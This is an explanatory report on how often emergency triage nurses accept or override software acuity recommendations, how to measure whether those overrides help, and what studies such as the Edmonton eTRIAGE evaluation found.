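# How often emergency triage nurses accept or override algorithmic acuity recommendations, and with what results

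## Triage levels, algorithmic recommendations and what counts as an override

Triage is the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care. In an emergency department, a nurse usually does this within minutes of a patient's arrival and assigns an acuity level from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). In some hospitals, software now recommends a level, which the nurse accepts or changes. Researchers have counted how often nurses do each, and some have checked whether the changes sorted patients better. The counts are hard to compare because hospitals use different scales and kinds of software, and because studies define disagreement with the algorithm differently.

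### What the nurse does, and what the level changes

According to *Emergency department triage*, an ethics paper, the triage nurse is normally the first person in the department to assess a patient, and has only the main complaint, the patient's general appearance and sometimes vital signs such as heart rate and temperature to go on. In *The Diagnostic Evaluation of the SINEH Cardiopulmonary Triage Scale*, a small study of 145 patients with chest pain or breathlessness, triage took 2.4 minutes on average and never more than five. Without test results, the nurse estimates how badly things could go if the patient waits, and does not make a diagnosis.

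A patient's triage level strongly affects what happens next. Patients at high acuity (levels 1 and 2) see a clinician within minutes, while departments often send those at low acuity (levels 4 and 5) to a separate stream, or fast track, for quick treatment and discharge, according to *Data Driven Approach Yields New Approach for Emergency Department Triage* in ACEP Now, the magazine of the American College of Emergency Physicians. Between 50% and 70% of patients are assigned level 3, and they face an uncertain course and long waits. A change of a single level can therefore matter a good deal. Going from 3 to 2 may get a patient a bed instead of a seat in the waiting room, and going from 3 to 4 may move them to the fast track.

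The number guarantees nothing, though. In a crowded department some level 2 patients wait too, even though they shouldn't.

### Two scales

Most of the evidence on overrides comes from hospitals that use one of two scales. The Emergency Severity Index (ESI) dates from 1998, and a 2019 count put it in 94% of US emergency departments. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) sets out the current version as four decision points, which the nurse takes in order:

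- A. Does the patient need an immediate lifesaving intervention, such as help with breathing? If yes, level 1.
- B. Is this a high-risk situation, or is the patient confused, or in severe pain or distress? If yes, level 2.
- C. How many different types of resource will the patient need before doctors can decide where the patient goes next? Two or more means level 3, one means level 4, none means level 5.
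- D. Are the vital signs worrying? For an adult, a heart rate above 100, a breathing rate above 20 or an oxygen saturation below 92% should make the nurse reconsider and perhaps choose a more urgent level.

In the resource count, all laboratory tests together count as one resource, so a blood count plus a chest X-ray makes two. Tablets, prescriptions and crutches don't count. A healthy three-year-old with an earache is therefore a level 5, and a 22-year-old with pain in the lower right abdomen, who will need blood tests, fluids and a scan, is a level 3. A 19-year-old with a sore throat is a level 4 if the department routinely takes throat cultures and a level 5 if it doesn't. This last case seems inconsistent with the association's position that a patient should need the same general resources in any emergency department, and it shows that nurses can reasonably disagree about the lower levels.

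The Canadian Triage and Acuity Scale (CTAS), introduced in 1999, works more like a lookup table. The nurse picks the presenting complaint from a standard national list, then applies modifiers that determine the level. In *Revisions to the Canadian Emergency Department Triage and Acuity Scale (CTAS) Guidelines*, Bullard, Musgrave and colleagues describe first-order modifiers, which cover vital signs, pain and how an injury happened, and second-order modifiers, which are specific to particular complaints. For example, chest pain without cardiac features becomes level 2 if the patient describes it as ripping or tearing, which can be a sign of a tear in the aorta. A frailty modifier raises some patients from level 4 or 5 to level 3.

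CTAS also attaches target times to its levels, which ESI does not. *Pediatric emergency triage systems* lists the targets for the children's version as immediate care for level 1, then 15 minutes, 30 minutes, one hour and two hours for levels 2 to 5. Busy departments routinely miss such targets, but Bullard and colleagues kept them as a guide to priority. They also state that the levels are "highly sensitive but not specific", meaning that the scale is intended to catch nearly everyone in danger and so assigns urgent levels to many people who turn out to be fine. A nurse who moves a patient to a less urgent level than CTAS indicates is therefore removing some of the safety margin that the scale's designers deliberately included.

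### Why hospitals wanted software

The case for software starts from how often triage goes wrong without it. The largest study, *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023), covered 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Kaiser Permanente emergency departments in Northern California between 2016 and 2020. No agreed standard existed for the "right" level, so the researchers built one. Five emergency physicians and three emergency nurses ranked treatments by how critical they are, and an algorithm then checked the electronic records to see whether the level assigned at each visit fitted the care the patient went on to receive. A level 3 patient who later needed a breathing tube counted as under-triaged (given a less urgent level than the condition warranted), while one who used fewer than two resources counted as over-triaged (given a more urgent level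 than warranted).

By these definitions, nurses over-triaged 28.9% of visits and under-triaged 3.3%, for a total mistriage rate of 32.2%.

That headline needs some care because the comparison assumes that the nurse could have known at triage exactly what the patient would need. It also counts a level 2 patient who used fewer than two resources as over-triaged, even though ESI assigns level 2 based on risk, not resources. If a nurse assigned level 2 to a patient with frightening symptoms and a single type of test then cleared the patient, the comparison would count that as a mistake. Sax and colleagues also report a stricter category of "meaningful" mistriage (for example, a level 2 or 3 patient who used no resources before discharge), and their counts for it add up to about 8% of visits. The hospitals used ESI version 4, which version 5 has since replaced.

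The results for the sickest patients are more worrying than the overall figures. Nurses had assigned level 1 or 2 to only 65.9% of those who needed a critical intervention. The rest included people in septic shock who were assigned level 3 and later put on a ventilator. Rates of under-triage varied threefold between hospitals. Black patients had an 18.5% higher relative risk of under-triage than White patients after adjustment for other characteristics. In *Ongoing Education, Outcomes-Focused Reviews Remain Key to Lasting Gains in Triage Accuracy*, Sax told Relias Media that she and her colleagues suspect the scale's subjectivity is partly to blame, and that a more objective and standardised approach could reduce both the variation and the bias.

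Some of the warning signs were in the patient's record, which software can check instantly but a nurse with two or three minutes may never look at. Patients on insulin or a related diabetes drug had a 30% higher risk of under-triage, and those who had been in intensive care in the previous month had a 37% higher risk. None of this shows that nurses do better with software than without it, but it explains why hospitals wanted to try it.

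### Rule-based and machine-learning tools

Two kinds of product are called triage software. A rule-based tool applies the written criteria of a triage scale to what the nurse enters. One example is the Canadian eCTAS, which McLeod, Thompson and colleagues (2020) describe in *Consistency of triage scores by presenting complaint* as a real-time tool designed to standardise how nurses apply CTAS. The nurse enters a complaint and its modifiers, and the software returns the level the guidelines assign to that combination.

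A machine-learning tool bases its recommendation on patterns in past visits. Developers may train it to predict patient outcomes, such as admission to intensive care, or the triage level that expert nurses would have chosen. Sax and colleagues cite one such tool, by Levin and colleagues, which separated middle-acuity patients better than ESI version 4 and was more sensitive in identifying those who needed a hospital bed.

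A nurse who overrides a rule-based tool is departing from the scale's criteria as the software applied them, and can usually trace the cause to a wrong entry, a modifier the software lacks, or a patient the criteria don't fit. Overriding a machine-learning tool means disagreeing with a statistical estimate, and there may be no written rule to check that estimate against. Override rates for the two kinds of tool therefore should not be averaged together.

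Canadian hospitals are still mostly dealing with the first kind of problem. The Canadian Association of Emergency Physicians' *CTAS NAC Committee Annual Report* describes the national rollout of a 2025 revision of CTAS and lists updating electronic triage systems as a significant burden on local IT staff. Exploring AI support for triage is a committee priority for the coming year.

Some tools display a level before the nurse has chosen one, so the nurse starts from the software's recommendation. Others ask for the nurse's level first and then show their own as a second opinion. The hospital can then record the nurse's first level, the software's level and the final level for each visit, and see how often nurses changed their level after seeing the software's. If the software's level is shown first, the hospital can record only that level and the final one.

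### Agreement, override and direction

An override occurs when the nurse assigns a final triage level that differs from the one the software displayed. The agreement rate is the share of visits in which the two levels match. Both terms apply only when the nurse saw the recommendation. Many studies run an algorithm on old records and compare its levels with those nurses had assigned. The differences they find are disagreements but not overrides, because the nurses never saw the algorithm's levels.

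An upward override moves a patient to a more urgent level, which has a smaller number because level 1 is the most urgent. A change from 3 to 2 is upward, and one from 3 to 4 is downward. Shared Health's guide to CTAS for Manitoba paramedics, the *Canadian Triage Acuity Scale (CTAS) Interactive Quick Look Booklet* (2023), uses the wording "highest (lowest number) acuity" to avoid confusion.

The direction of an override does not show whether the nurse over-triaged or under-triaged the patient. In an invented example, a 74-year-old man arrives with a cough and a fever. His heart rate is 96, his breathing rate is 20 and his oxygen saturation is 94%, all within the ESI limits, and the software recommends level 3. The nurse notices that he doesn't know what day it is, and his daughter says he was perfectly clear at breakfast. New confusion is a criterion for level 2, so the nurse assigns level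 2. Two hours later he needs a ventilation mask to breathe, and he goes on to intensive care. The software had under-triaged him, and the nurse's upward override corrected the error.

Now suppose that he missed the question because his hearing aid battery was flat. He has blood tests and a chest X-ray, and goes home with antibiotics. The software's level 3 was right, and the same override was over-triage. The override changes the level in the same direction in both versions; only the patient's condition differs.

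| Software displays | Nurse assigns | Condition warranted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | Upward override that corrects under-triage |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | Upward override that causes over-triage |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Upward override that reduces under-triage but leaves some |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | Downward override that corrects over-triage |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | Downward override that causes under-triage |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | Agreement that leaves under-triage in place |

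The third column is the hardest to fill in. Studies use different methods, but they often rely on critical-care outcomes (death in hospital or admission to intensive care).

Some overrides are made for reasons unrelated to the patient, but in a spreadsheet they would look just like clinical disagreement. When new CTAS criteria came in before the software was updated, Southern Health, a health region in Manitoba, told its nurses to override the system and give a rationale if they wanted to use the new modifiers. The Emergency Nurses Association describes another kind of change, in which colleagues press the triage nurse to downgrade patients because the department is full. It calls this dangerous because the level should reflect the patient's risk, not the number of free beds.

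### What an agreement rate leaves out

If a hospital reports that nurses accepted 90% of recommendations, the nurses may have weighed each one and agreed with it, or they may have clicked through without considering them.

A nurse and an algorithm will sometimes agree by chance, and more often when most visits fall in one triage level. In the Kaiser Permanente data, 61% of visits were at level 3. If a nurse and an algorithm each assigned levels at random in the proportions found there, they would agree on about 45% of visits (the sum of the squares of each level's share). An agreement rate of 60% or 70% is therefore less impressive than it sounds.

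Final triage levels don't show whether a nurse chose the software's level independently or because of the recommendation. Suppose that in 100 visits the nurse records a level before seeing the software's. The two levels match in 75 visits. In the other 25, the nurse switches to the software's level in 15 and keeps the original level in 10. The final agreement rate is 90%, and the hospital can review the 15 switches. If the software had displayed its level first, the hospital might have recorded the same 90%, but it couldn't tell which patients would have had a different level without the software. Even the 15 recorded switches are ambiguous, because a nurse may change a level after noticing something they had missed or just to avoid overriding the software.

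The underlying concern is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when one's own evidence contradicts it. A high agreement rate can occur with a lot of automation bias or none. Detecting the bias requires visits or experiments in which the recommendation was wrong and the nurse had enough information to notice.

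## How to tell whether an override improved triage

When a nurse accepts a recommendation, the final acuity level is the same as the software's, so both are either right or wrong. Any difference in accuracy between the nurses' final levels and the software's levels on the same visits therefore comes entirely from overrides. A hospital can calculate how much overrides helped or hurt if it knows which patients' levels nurses changed and which of those patients needed urgent care.

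For the sickest patients the calculation is short. Sensitivity is the share of patients needing critical care whom triage placed at high acuity. Overrides change it by this amount:

(critical patients moved up into high acuity − critical patients moved down out of it) ÷ all critical patients

### A worked example

In a hypothetical department with 1,000 visits, 50 patients need critical care. The software rates 250 patients as high acuity, including 40 of those 50. Nurses upgrade 50 patients to high acuity, 4 of whom need critical care, and downgrade 30 from high acuity, 1 of whom needs critical care. The high-acuity group now includes 43 of the 50 patients who need critical care, up from 40, so sensitivity rises from 80% to 86%.

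The gain has a price. Of the upward moves, 46 put someone at high acuity who didn't need critical care, while the downward moves took 29 such patients out. Patients wrongly rated high acuity therefore rise from 210 to 227. Nurses and software agree on the high-acuity split in 92% of visits, because nurses moved 80 patients out of 1,000 across it. (Agreement on all five levels could be lower, since a change from 4 to 5 doesn't cross the line.)

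Whether this counts as an improvement depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. The nurses' overrides raised the total number of errors from 220 (10 missed critical patients and 210 patients wrongly rated high) to 234, but few clinicians would weigh the two kinds equally. The overrides caught three more critical patients and added 17 unnecessary high ratings, just under six for each extra patient caught. Anyone who thinks that missing a critical patient is at least six times as bad as an unnecessary high rating should prefer the nurses' levels. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) builds this choice into a general method for comparing people's decisions with and without an algorithm's advice. The method gives a missed case a weight of 1, varies the weight of a false alarm, and works out at which weights the advice helps.

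Scoring upward and downward overrides separately is also useful, because the combined figure of 86% doesn't show how their results differ. The upward overrides gave high ratings to four critical patients and to 46 patients who didn't need them. The downward ones freed 29 high-acuity places but missed one critical patient. A hospital could reasonably welcome the upward overrides and worry about the downward ones.

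### Better than chance, and better than a lower threshold

Of the 50 patients whom nurses moved up to high acuity, 4 needed critical care, which is more than random choices would be expected to catch. The software rated 750 patients below high acuity, and only 10 of them were critical, so moving up 50 at random would catch about 0.7 critical patients. It rated 250 patients high, including 40 critical ones, so moving down 30 at random would take about 4.8 critical patients out of the high-acuity group.

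| | Software alone | After the nurses' overrides | After random overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical patients at high acuity | 40 | 43 | about 36 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 86% | about 72% |
| Other patients at high acuity | 210 | 227 | about 234 |
| All patients at high acuity | 250 | 270 | 270 |

The nurses' overrides did some good, while random overrides would have done real damage. However, the counts are small. Random upward overrides would include four or more critical patients about 3 times in 1,000, but random downward overrides would include one or none about 3 times in 100. Because critical patients are rare, a real study needs a great many visits to show much about downward overrides.

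Beating chance is a fairly weak test. The nurses' final ratings put 270 patients at high acuity, 20 more than the software's, and anyone who rates more patients high will catch more of the critical ones. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) addresses the same problem for bail judges, who see an algorithm's advice on whether to release a defendant before trial. A judge may override the advice because she reads the defendant's risk differently, or because she prefers to release more people. The paper therefore compares each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge only wants a different release rate, the defendants she releases will have the same misconduct rate as those the algorithm would release. Any remaining difference reflects how well each ranks defendants by risk.

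In the invented department, the same test would have the software add its 20 next-riskiest patients, so that it also rates 270 as high acuity. It would match the nurses if three of those 20 were critical, a rate of 15%. The rate was 16% among the patients it had already rated high, and patients just below a sensible cut-off should be less sick than the average patient above it, so the software would probably fall short. That suggests the nurses noticed something the software did not account for. The test requires a risk score, which machine-learning tools usually produce. A rule-based tool may give only an acuity level, which is not enough to identify the next 20 patients.

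### What counts as the right level

The example so far assumes that we know which 50 patients needed critical care, and that critical care is the outcome that matters. In practice, researchers have to choose a reference standard for the "right" triage level, and none is generally accepted. *Performance of triage systems in emergency care* (Zachariasse, van der Hagen and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 66 studies of triage scales, many of which used several standards. These were hospital admission (47 studies), resource use as defined by the ESI (14), intensive care (13), death in the emergency department (12), and expert opinion (9).

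Later outcomes are easy to extract from records and don't depend on anyone's opinion of the triage nurse, but they are imprecise measures of urgency. A patient with a severe allergic reaction may need adrenaline within minutes and go home the same day, so level 1 would look like over-triage if critical care were the standard. Hospital admission is even less precise, since doctors admit some people who could safely have waited hours. Death in the emergency department is a better measure of urgency but is too rare to be much use, at about 0.2% of adults in the studies that Zachariasse and colleagues examined.

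Deaths later in the hospital stay can also be a misleading measure, because faster care wouldn't have prevented some of them. Mirhaghi (2025), in *Comment on van wegen et al*, cites a comparison of three triage scales in which in-hospital mortality in the least urgent category was 0.8% for ESI, 6.3% for the Manchester Triage System and 12.4% for a Dutch scale. This was interpreted as a sign that ESI might separate urgent from non-urgent patients better. That may be right, but deaths in the least urgent category also include patients such as someone with terminal cancer who arrives with constipation and dies on a ward two weeks later.

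Resource use is a suitable measure for the lower ESI levels because nurses assign those levels by predicting it. Outside ESI, researchers don't agree on what to count. *Validity of the Paediatric Canadian Triage Acuity Scale in a Tertiary Hospital* counted any medication, laboratory test or imaging, whereas an earlier study of elderly patients counted CT scans and specialist consultations. The two studies reached opposite conclusions about how well CTAS predicts resource use. Whether an override improved triage could therefore depend on the definition of resource use.

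Unlike outcome data, expert review can show that a nurse chose a sensible level given what they knew at the time, even if the patient turned out to be fine. But reviewers usually have only the written notes. In *The use of a dedicated neurological triage system improves process times*, researchers who rated past patients from documents sorted them only into "acute" and "non-acute", and they expected even that to be skewed because the reviewers had never seen the patients. Experts also disagree with each other. *Accuracy of the Emergency Department Triage System using the Emergency Severity Index* cites agreement between ESI raters ranging from 0.46 to 0.91 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. At the low end of that range, two experts may well disagree about whether an override was a correction or an error.

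Some studies save effort by asking an expert to review only the cases where the clinician and the algorithm disagreed. In *Safety and accuracy of AI in triaging patients in the emergency department* (Alomari, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025), emergency physicians assigned CTAS levels to 138 patients, ChatGPT then assigned its own, and a senior consultant settled the cases where they differed. This is enough to decide which of the two triaged better, because the cases where they agreed affect both scores equally, but it can't show how often they agreed on the wrong level. The method also works only if the expert doesn't know which level came from the clinician, and an override note explaining the nurse's reasons would reveal that.

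A combined standard avoids relying on any single sign. For nearly 300,000 emergency visits, *Validity of the Manchester Triage System in emergency care* used three urgency categories that an expert panel had built from several items, on the grounds that no single item separates high from low urgency. The paper still describes the result as a proxy. The standard that Sax and colleagues built for the Kaiser Permanente hospitals is also a combined one.

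Researchers also favor a machine-learning tool over the nurse if they score overrides by the outcomes the tool was trained to predict. The tool described in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* predicts death in hospital or intensive care, emergency surgery within 12 hours, and hospital admission, then converts the predicted probabilities into a triage level. A nurse who moves a patient to level 2 for severe pain is following the ESI criteria, but under this scoring the override counts as wrong whenever the patient goes home.

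### The level changes the outcome

Even perfectly measured outcomes can mislead, because an override can change the outcome used to judge it. Suppose the software recommends level 3 for a woman with an early blood infection, and the nurse moves her to level 2. She gets antibiotics quickly, improves and goes home, so the override looks like over-triage in the records. Had the nurse accepted level 3, the woman might have waited two hours and ended up in intensive care, and the records would then have shown that level 2 was right. Outcome records can therefore make a successful upward override look unnecessary, while they still show the harm from a downward one.

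Simple comparisons can be misleading about how much a triage level affects patients, because emergency departments see the sickest patients first and the sickest cost the most to treat. In *Just a Minute*, Woodworth and Holmes studied 187,149 visits to a large urban emergency department between 2008 and 2013. In a simple comparison, each extra hour of waiting was associated with an 8% lower cost of care. Controlling for age, sex, diagnosis and triage level shrank this association but didn't reverse it.

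Woodworth and Holmes then used the fact that patients don't choose their triage nurse. They judged how strict each nurse was by how the nurse triaged sprained ankles, which vary little in urgency. They classed nurses as stringent if their median ankle patient got level 4 or 5, and as lenient otherwise. Patients on the border between levels 2 and 3 waited about nine minutes longer with a stringent nurse, for reasons unrelated to how sick they were. From such differences, Woodworth and Holmes estimated that an extra hour of waiting raises the cost of care by about 30% for patients on the border of levels 1 and 2, and by 21% for those on the border of 2 and 3. They found no clear effect between levels 3 and 4.

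Those figures are extrapolated from differences of a few minutes to a full hour, and they measure cost, which is only a stand-in for health. They also group patients by the level the nurse assigned, which depends partly on how strict the nurse is. The reversal of sign is still a useful warning, because nurses are most likely to change the levels of borderline patients. *Triage Judgments in the Emergency Department* (Chan and Gruber, 2019), a conference abstract, also reports an effect on deaths. It covers about 11 million visits to Veterans Health Administration hospitals and finds that patients were as good as randomly assigned to triage nurses by arrival time. Among patients with some predicted risk of dying, a difference of one standard deviation between nurses changed mortality by 20%. Waiting times and assigned ESI levels together explained up to 80% of the nurses' effect.

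Comparing outcomes after accepted and overridden recommendations, as researchers did for 229,744 Canadian emergency visits, tests the triage decision and the treatment together. Signs recorded on arrival, such as dangerously low blood pressure, are less affected by this problem because the nurse's decision can't have changed them, but they cover only part of what makes a patient urgent.

### What nurses see, and which nurses see it

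Triage software uses only the information entered in the record, but a nurse can also see that a patient is grey and sweating, or hear a parent say that the child has never been this quiet. If such signs prompt an override, two patients with identical records may differ a good deal in how sick they are. Statistical adjustment for age, vital signs and complaint can't remove that difference, since the record doesn't contain it. If overridden patients do badly even after adjustment, the reason may only be that nurses recognised which patients were sicker.

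Extra information can also mislead. In the bail study, Angelova and colleagues found that the judges who beat the algorithm seemed to use relevant facts it lacked. In a survey, those judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. These weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants just after hearing that someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Similarly, a triage nurse who recently missed a heart attack might rate low-risk patients with chest pain as too urgent.

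It is unclear what a nurse's override rate shows about skill. Angelova and colleagues cite work by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, who found that hiring managers with high override rates made worse hires. But in their own study of judges, the stronger and weaker ones overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper. Nurses also work different shifts, and one who mostly covers the ambulance entrance will see more patients whose acuity the software gets wrong than one who works weekday mornings. A gap in accuracy between the high- and low-agreement nurses at Yale New Haven Health could therefore come from skill or from the patients they happened to see.

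### Randomly showing or hiding the recommendation

The cleanest method is to compute the recommendation for every patient but show it to nurses for only a random half. The two groups then differ only by chance in both recorded and unrecorded characteristics, so any difference in results beyond chance comes from showing the recommendation.

Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that this design also avoids much of the missing-outcome problem, because it doesn't require knowing which individual high-acuity patients could have waited. In a hypothetical example with 1,000 patients in each group, nurses without the recommendation leave 700 patients below high acuity, of whom 12 deteriorate and 688 are fine. Nurses with the recommendation leave 690, of whom 8 deteriorate and 682 are fine. The recommendation has therefore prevented four misses, but six fewer patients were correctly left at a lower level.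 Since both groups contain about the same number of patients who would have been fine at a lower level, about six more must have been assigned high acuity unnecessarily.

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge saw a risk assessment in a random subset of bail hearings. The judge's decision matched the algorithm's recommendation in about 70% of cases when the judge couldn't see it and about 75% when the judge could, so most of the agreement would have occurred anyway. Seeing the recommendation did not change the judge's error rate. The algorithm on its own tended to do worse than the judge, mainly because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have stayed out of trouble.

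A recommendation can also change decisions without adding information. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail decisions made with and without a recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30% to 40%, and Albright suggests that judges felt less exposed to blame if the decision went wrong. A nurse who accepts the software's recommendation of level 3 may be similarly protected from blame.

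The nearest example in emergency care is a Copenhagen trial, *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021), which tested software that monitored emergency calls. About 70% of the dispatchers were nurses. When the software detected a possible cardiac arrest, it alerted the dispatcher in a random half of calls and only logged the detection in the rest. Among 654 confirmed arrests, dispatchers recognised 93.1% with the alert and 90.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial was sized to detect a gain of ten percentage points, which was impossible because dispatchers already recognised 90.5% of arrests unaided.

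Of the 2,581 alerts shown to dispatchers, 2,122 were false, so a dispatcher who ignored one was usually right. Dispatchers who saw alerts still missed 22 arrests that the software had flagged, and those look like bad overrides. The main comparison excluded false alarms, as planned in advance, so it measured whether alerts helped with true arrests but not whether they led dispatchers to send help where nobody needed it.

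Unlike most defendants at bail hearings, emergency patients share a queue, so moving one up pushes others back, including patients in the comparison group. This breaks the assumption in Ben-Michael and colleagues' method that one case doesn't affect another. The method also assumes that the recommendation affects the outcome only through the human decision, which would be false if a doctor saw the software's level on the screen and hurried. Showing the recommendation on randomly chosen shifts, and only to the triage nurse, would reduce both problems.

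### Recording the nurse's level first

An easier option is to use tools that have nurses enter their own level before they see the software's. Researchers can then apply the identity separately to the visits where the nurse switched to the software's level and to those where the nurse didn't. If switching catches four critical patients whom the nurse's first level missed, and misses one whom it caught, the advice helped on those visits, at least by that measure.

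The level a nurse records before seeing the software's may not be the one they would have chosen without any software. Some nurses will take less care because a second opinion is coming, and others will defend an answer they have already committed to. Zachariasse and colleagues similarly noted that studies in which the same nurse applied two triage scales to one patient, one after the other, probably make the scales look more alike than they are. Combining the two designs would help. Nurses would always record a first level, and the software would display its own only on randomly chosen shifts.

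### Near-random allocation to nurses

If a hospital won't randomise, the staffing rota may partly substitute for randomisation. Patients who arrive at the same hour on the same kind of day are much alike, whichever nurse is free to see them. If some nurses override more often than others, comparing their patients' outcomes shows the effect of the extra overrides.

Angelova and colleagues used this approach on 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges. Judges overrode 18% of the algorithm's recommendations (12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain). At the same release rates, their decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have. When they overrode the algorithm, about 90% of judges did worse than it and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than random choices. Nobody can observe how detained defendants would have behaved if released, so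 without the near-random allocation of cases, the data would have been compatible with anything from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

Those results shouldn't be used to predict how nurses will perform. The judges mostly decided from a written report before the hearing, whereas a triage nurse sees the patient in person. The method also depends on the decision-maker having a single aim. The law gave the judges one, preventing misconduct before trial, but triage has to allow for pain and distress as well as danger. Finally, patients must be allocated to nurses close to randomly in practice. If the charge nurse assigns the most experienced colleague to triage whenever the waiting room fills up, the comparison is no longer valid.

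## Edmonton, 2003–2004: duty nurses and study nurses using the same tool

An early count of overrides comes from the Royal Alexandra Hospital in Edmonton, an inner-city teaching hospital with about 67,000 emergency visits a year. In July 2003 it adopted eTRIAGE, a rule-based tool built on CTAS, as its standard method of triage. *The effect of training on nurse agreement using an electronic triage system* (Dong, Bullard and colleagues, 2007) describes a later study there in which two nurses used the tool to triage each patient, one after the other. The duty nurse accepted almost every level the software proposed. The study nurse, who repeated the assessment for research, overrode the software about four times as often.

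### How eTRIAGE works

The nurse picks the patient's complaint from a standard list, and the screen shows the CTAS criteria for that complaint, grouped by level. Dong's master's thesis, *Reliability and Validity of a Computer-assisted Emergency Department Triage System* (2005), reproduces the screen for pain behind the breastbone. The criteria include shock for level 1, pain of 8 to 10 out of 10 for level 2, pain of 4 to 7 for level 3, and milder pain for level 4. The nurse selects the criteria that apply and enters the vital signs, and the tool proposes a level.

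To override the tool's recommendation, the nurse chooses another level and gives a reason, such as "impression of higher acuity" or "pain score not equal to presentation". The developers wanted nurses to do this when their judgement called for it, and hoped to use the reasons to find where CTAS itself needed changing.

### Two assessments of each patient

The study ran in two rounds, both on afternoons and evenings. In autumn 2003 the duty nurses came from the department's whole triage staff of 77. Only 24 of the 77 had taken a three-hour course, and the hospital relied on them to teach the others during ordinary shifts. In spring 2004 the duty nurses were eight volunteers with a median of seven years' triage experience, and each had had three more hours of teaching.

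The duty nurse always assessed the patient first, for safety, and sent them to the waiting room or a treatment area. One of two study nurses then questioned the patient again, without knowing the duty nurse's level, and made a new eTRIAGE entry. The study nurse's result went into a separate database and had no effect on the patient's care. The researchers obtained complete pairs of assessments for 513 patients in autumn and 555 in spring.

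| | Patients | Overrides | Override rate | Upward | Downward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty nurses, autumn 2003 | 513 | 9 | 1.8% | 4 | 5 |
| Duty nurses, spring 2004 | 555 | 15 | 2.7% | 10 | 5 |
| Study nurses, autumn 2003 | 513 | 54 | 10.5% | 14 | 40 |
| Study nurses, spring 2004 | 555 | 43 | 7.7% | 13 | 30 |

Over both rounds, duty nurses overrode 2.2% of recommendations and study nurses 9.1%. The article's abstract gives a figure of "approximately 10%" for both periods, which fits only the study nurses. Quoting it as the rate for working triage nurses overstates their rate about fourfold. The article's table shows the duty nurses' overrides rising from 9 to 15, a change small enough to be due to chance, yet the article reports a fall and attributes it to their growing experience.

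The two groups differed mostly in how often they lowered the recommended level. Duty nurses made 14 upward overrides and 10 downward ones, while study nurses made 27 upward and 70 downward. In the spring round, the upward counts were nearly the same, at 10 and 13. The main question is why study nurses lowered levels so often when duty nurses rarely did.

### Most of the disagreement arose before any override

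The duty nurse and the study nurse each took a separate history and entered her own findings, so the software could propose level 2 to one and level 3 to the other for the same patient. The table therefore doesn't show how two groups of nurses responded to the same advice.

The final levels suggest that this happened often. Study nurses placed 225 of the 1,068 patients at high acuity, and duty nurses placed 145. Yet study nurses mostly lowered the software's level when they overrode it, while duty nurses raised it slightly more often than they lowered it. The software almost certainly proposed more urgent levels to the study nurses, which also gave them more to lower.

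Dong's thesis includes a full cross-tabulation of the two nurses' levels for the spring round. It covers 569 pairs, 14 more than the later article. The extra pairs are probably the 14 occasions when a nurse skipped the criteria and typed in a level (duty nurses did this 11 times and study nurses three). The software presumably had no level to propose in those cases, so they are not overrides in the sense used here, though Dong counts them as overrides.

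The two nurses assigned different levels to 232 of those 569 patients. Together they overrode the tool 73 times, by the thesis's broader count, so at least 159 of the disagreements involved no override and must have arisen because the nurses made different entries in the tool. A hospital that looked only at override rates would miss most of the variation between its nurses.

Researchers usually report this kind of agreement as kappa, which corrects for matches expected by chance. In the spring data the nurses matched exactly on 59% of patients, and chance alone would produce about 32%. Kappa divides that 27-point gain over chance by the largest possible gain, 68 points, which gives 0.40. Dong and colleagues mainly used a quadratic weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for disagreements, falling from 15/16 for a one-level difference to zero for a four-level difference. On that measure,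 agreement was 0.55 in autumn and 0.65 in spring.

That looks like a benefit of training, but the margins of error overlap. The spring nurses were also volunteers, and by then their department had used the software for six more months.

Some of the disagreement came from interviewing the patient twice, since patients can change their story and blood pressure can change within minutes. In *Inter-rater reliability of a computerized presenting-complaint–linked triage system*, a study by Grafstein, Innes and colleagues (2003) at St. Paul's Hospital in Vancouver, the second nurse listened to the first nurse's interview and made her own entry on a dummy terminal. The two nurses still chose different levels for about a quarter of patients (exact agreement was 74%, and quadratic weighted kappa was 0.75). The shared interview may not account for all of the improvement over Edmonton, because the Vancouver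 software was different and linked each complaint to a narrow range of levels.

Nurses may also deliberately influence the software's proposal through what they enter. Suppose a man with chest pain rates it 8 out of 10 while chatting comfortably with his wife. A nurse who thinks level 2 is too high can enter the 8 and override the result, or she can enter a 7, which removes that reason for level 2. Entering a 7 would look like agreement with the software. The Edmonton data don't show whether or how often nurses did this.

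### Workload, effort and confidence

When Dong and colleagues asked the study nurses about the gap, two explanations came up. Duty nurses may have felt too pressed in a crowded department to spend time on an override. The study nurses may also have become more expert and comfortable with the software than the duty nurses, because there were only two of them.

#### Crowding

Every two hours during the spring round, Dong recorded how busy the department was. Agreement between the nurses barely changed when the hospital was turning ambulances away (a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.68, against 0.70 at other times). It was lower when the duty nurses rated themselves as busy (0.55, against 0.74), though the margins of error again overlap.

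This study is a poor test of whether crowding reduces overrides. It did not count overrides separately for busy and quiet periods. The study nurses were also too busy to fill in the crowding form in 23 of the 66 two-hour periods, which were probably among the most crowded. And there may have been no quiet periods to compare with, since a median of 15 admitted patients were waiting in the department for a ward bed.

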